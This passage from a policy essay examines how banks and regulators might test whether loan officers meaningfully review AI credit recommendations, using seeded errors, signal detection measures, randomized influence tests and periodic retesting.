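| Objections to 60 wrong recommendations | Objections to 200 right ones | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|
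| 45 (75%) | 10 (5%) | 2.3 |
| 45 (75%) | 100 (50%) | 0.7 |
| 45 (75%) | 150 (75%) | 0 |

The last team can't tell right from wrong recommendations at all, despite its respectable catch rate.

Even the best of these teams might do more harm than good. With a 2% error rate, 1,000 recommendations include 20 wrong ones and 980 right ones. The team would correct 15 of the wrong ones and spoil 49 of the right ones, so the number of bad decisions would rise from 20 to 54. Review reduces the number of errors only if

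catch rate × error rate > false-alarm rate × (1 − error rate)

For this team, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 1.5%. A more accurate system makes this condition harder to meet, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations that officers could wrongly reverse. The bank could reduce the damage by sending each objection to a second officer instead of reversing the recommendation immediately. It might also accept some false alarms. A bad loan costs a bank more than a lost customer, so it may want officers to object readily to approvals, while applicants would rather they objected readily to refusals. An audit should report objections to approvals and objections to refusals separately.

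A result also applies only to the screen the officers used. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* used signal detection theory in two online experiments where people checked information that AI had extracted. What they were told beforehand and how the screen presented the results both changed how well they detected errors. A bank that redesigns its software therefore can't assume that the catch rate it measured before still holds.

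### What airports have learned from test images

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Screeners search X-ray pictures of baggage for weapons that almost never appear, and people miss more threats when threats are rare. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to some of the pictures. This gives screeners more to find, provides feedback on their performance, and produces a hit rate for each person. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

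Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, examined whether the fake threats look real. Screeners at the European airport they studied caught 88% of them. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object, and some lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray and 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

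The raters had an hour's instruction in what to look for, so they may have noticed more flaws than they would at work. They found only 14% of the images artificial in general. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the method still serves its purpose, since about two-thirds of the images seemed realistic. That seems right for keeping screeners alert, but it is less reassuring for measuring their performance, because a screener who recognises a test image gets credit for finding a weapon.

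A bank can test whether its loan officers catch mistakes by planting errors in loan files. An extra zero in an applicant's income is easy to spot. Real mistakes are likely to be subtler, and the bank could find better examples in its past complaints and corrections. Someone outside the lending department should choose the errors, since a manager whose bonus depends on the result has an incentive to pick obvious ones. Officers can also cheat by warning each other that a test has started.

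Planting too many errors at once can also distort the result. If the bank puts all 60 errors into one batch of 1,000 files that already contains 20 natural ones, the error rate rises from 2% to 8%. Officers who keep finding mistakes will probably search harder, so the catch rate will look better than it is in an ordinary month. Spreading the errors over a year would reduce this effect and make the test harder to recognise. Continuing to plant a few errors permanently would also improve the review somewhat, as it does in baggage screening, although the catch rate might fall if the bank stopped.

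A test error must never reach a customer, so the software has to intercept the file after the officer decides and before any letter goes out. Staff should know that the bank runs such tests, but not which files are tests. The ICO's toolkit suggests a similar option, which it calls "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to make sure that their input is meaningful.

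### How far the recommendation moves the decision

The influence tests in American and European law concern how much the software's output weighs in the decision, which catch rates don't measure. It is also hard to measure from live data. Officers refuse more of the applicants the software recommends refusing, but those applicants are mostly weaker, and the officers might have refused them anyway.

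Random assignment solves this problem. The bank takes comparable files, attaches "accept" or "reject" to each by the equivalent of a coin toss, and has officers decide:

measured influence = rejection rate when the AI says reject − rejection rate when it says accept

Suppose officers reject 120 of 200 files marked "reject" and 50 of 200 marked "accept". The recommendation's influence is 60% − 25%, or 35 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 26 to 44. Zero would mean the recommendation made no difference, and 100 would mean the officers always followed it. Another 200 files with no recommendation would show how far each recommendation shifts the rejection rate. If officers reject 40% of those, "reject" adds 20 points and "accept" subtracts 15.

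The bank should do this with long-closed files. With live applicants, a coin toss would deny some people loans they deserved and give others debts they can't repay. The drawback is that nothing depends on the answer in a closed file, and officers who suspect this may be less careful than usual, or more careful if they think someone is watching.

Managers can get almost any result from the test by choosing which files go into it. Officers will refuse a hopeless applicant and accept an excellent one whatever the screen recommends, so a test full of such applicants would show that the recommendations have almost no influence on decisions. Files near the cut-off would show much more influence, but they would overstate it for applications as a whole. An auditor could draw the files at random from a past year and report the borderline ones separately.

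High influence doesn't by itself mean that the review is poor. An officer who knows from experience that the software is usually right has good reason to give it weight, and a team with an influence of 35 points might have an excellent catch rate. But if the measured influence is 90 points, the bank can hardly claim that the software only assists. The legislature would still have to decide where between 35 and 90 points influence becomes "material" or "principal".

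A bank can also test this in daily work by having officers record a provisional decision before they see the software's recommendation. It can then count how often officers disagreed with the software and how often they switched to its recommendation. If they disagreed in 100 cases and switched in 95, their own judgement had little effect. Fewer switches would be harder to interpret, because an officer who expects to follow the software anyway may enter the first provisional answer that comes to mind.

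### When the evidence arrives too late

Systems are usually classified before launch, but evidence of real review appears only after people have worked with the system for some time, and enforcement can take much longer. Uber says it ended its temporary fraud blocks in 2021 and its ratings-based deactivations in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), but the Dutch fine came only in August 2026. A fine that comes years late can still deter other companies, but correcting a classification after four years doesn't protect the people affected in the meantime.

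A bank could do some of the testing before launch, using its own officers, closed files and the new software, to expose a hopeless arrangement early. But the officers would be new to the system and probably more careful than usual. Sterz and colleagues explain that automation bias is especially likely when a system works reliably, and that a long period without bad consequences can produce "learned carelessness". Tests before launch are therefore more likely to overstate the later catch rate than to understate it.

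One response is to classify systems provisionally. The law could treat a hiring or lending system as high-impact at first and relax some duties once the deployer has, say, six months of good results. Or it could exempt the system until tests show that the review is poor. Exempting first is cheaper for firms, but the earliest applicants would bear the risk, and the firm would benefit from never running the test. Either way, the results apply only to the deployer that was tested, so any relaxation would have to be decided separately for each deployer, even if several banks use the same credit model.

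Periodic retesting can show whether reviewers have become careless since the last test. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, note that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests, or whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger one. Small tests would also miss many declines in performance. If the true catch rate fell from 75% to 60% between two tests of 60 errors each, a standard statistical comparison would fail to detect the drop more than half the time. The bank would need about 150 errors in each test for an 80% chance of detecting it. Retesting after every major update, and whenever caseloads rise sharply, seems more useful than retesting only on fixed dates.

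A burden of proof determines who loses when there is no evidence, and neither arrangement does this. Placing the burden on the deployer makes sense because the deployer sets the caseload, keeps the logs and can run the tests, while a rejected applicant can do none of this. The ICO's findings on recruitment suggest the rule would matter. Most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, but they couldn't consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on the scores. The ICO now expects employers either to ensure meaningful human involvement for every candidate or to apply the safeguards for solely automated decisions.

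A burden of proof achieves little if any kind of evidence can satisfy it. Langer and colleagues compare checklists, which are simple but can certify oversight that doesn't work, with experiments, which measure whether it works but require money and expertise. They suggest combining the two, for instance by testing people when a checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and that organisations can always justify their arrangement afterwards as the best possible. European and international standards bodies were still working on such standards in 2025, and a year later Gaube and colleagues still listed evaluating oversight as an open problem. Until there is a standard, regulators could at least require deployers to state their pass mark, choice of errors and acceptable rate of false alarms before testing begins.

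The best arrangement would combine all three responses. Every system would start in the regulated class, and any lighter duties would last only while the deployer renews its test results. This would add little review time for a large lender. Reviewing 150 seeded errors at 15 minutes each takes 37.5 hours, compared with 12,500 hours for 50,000 real applications, though designing the errors and confirming the correct files would take more time. For a small lender with 500 applications a year, 150 fake files would increase its officers' work by almost a third. The lender could pool its results with similar lenders that use the same software and procedures, or keep the ordinary duties.
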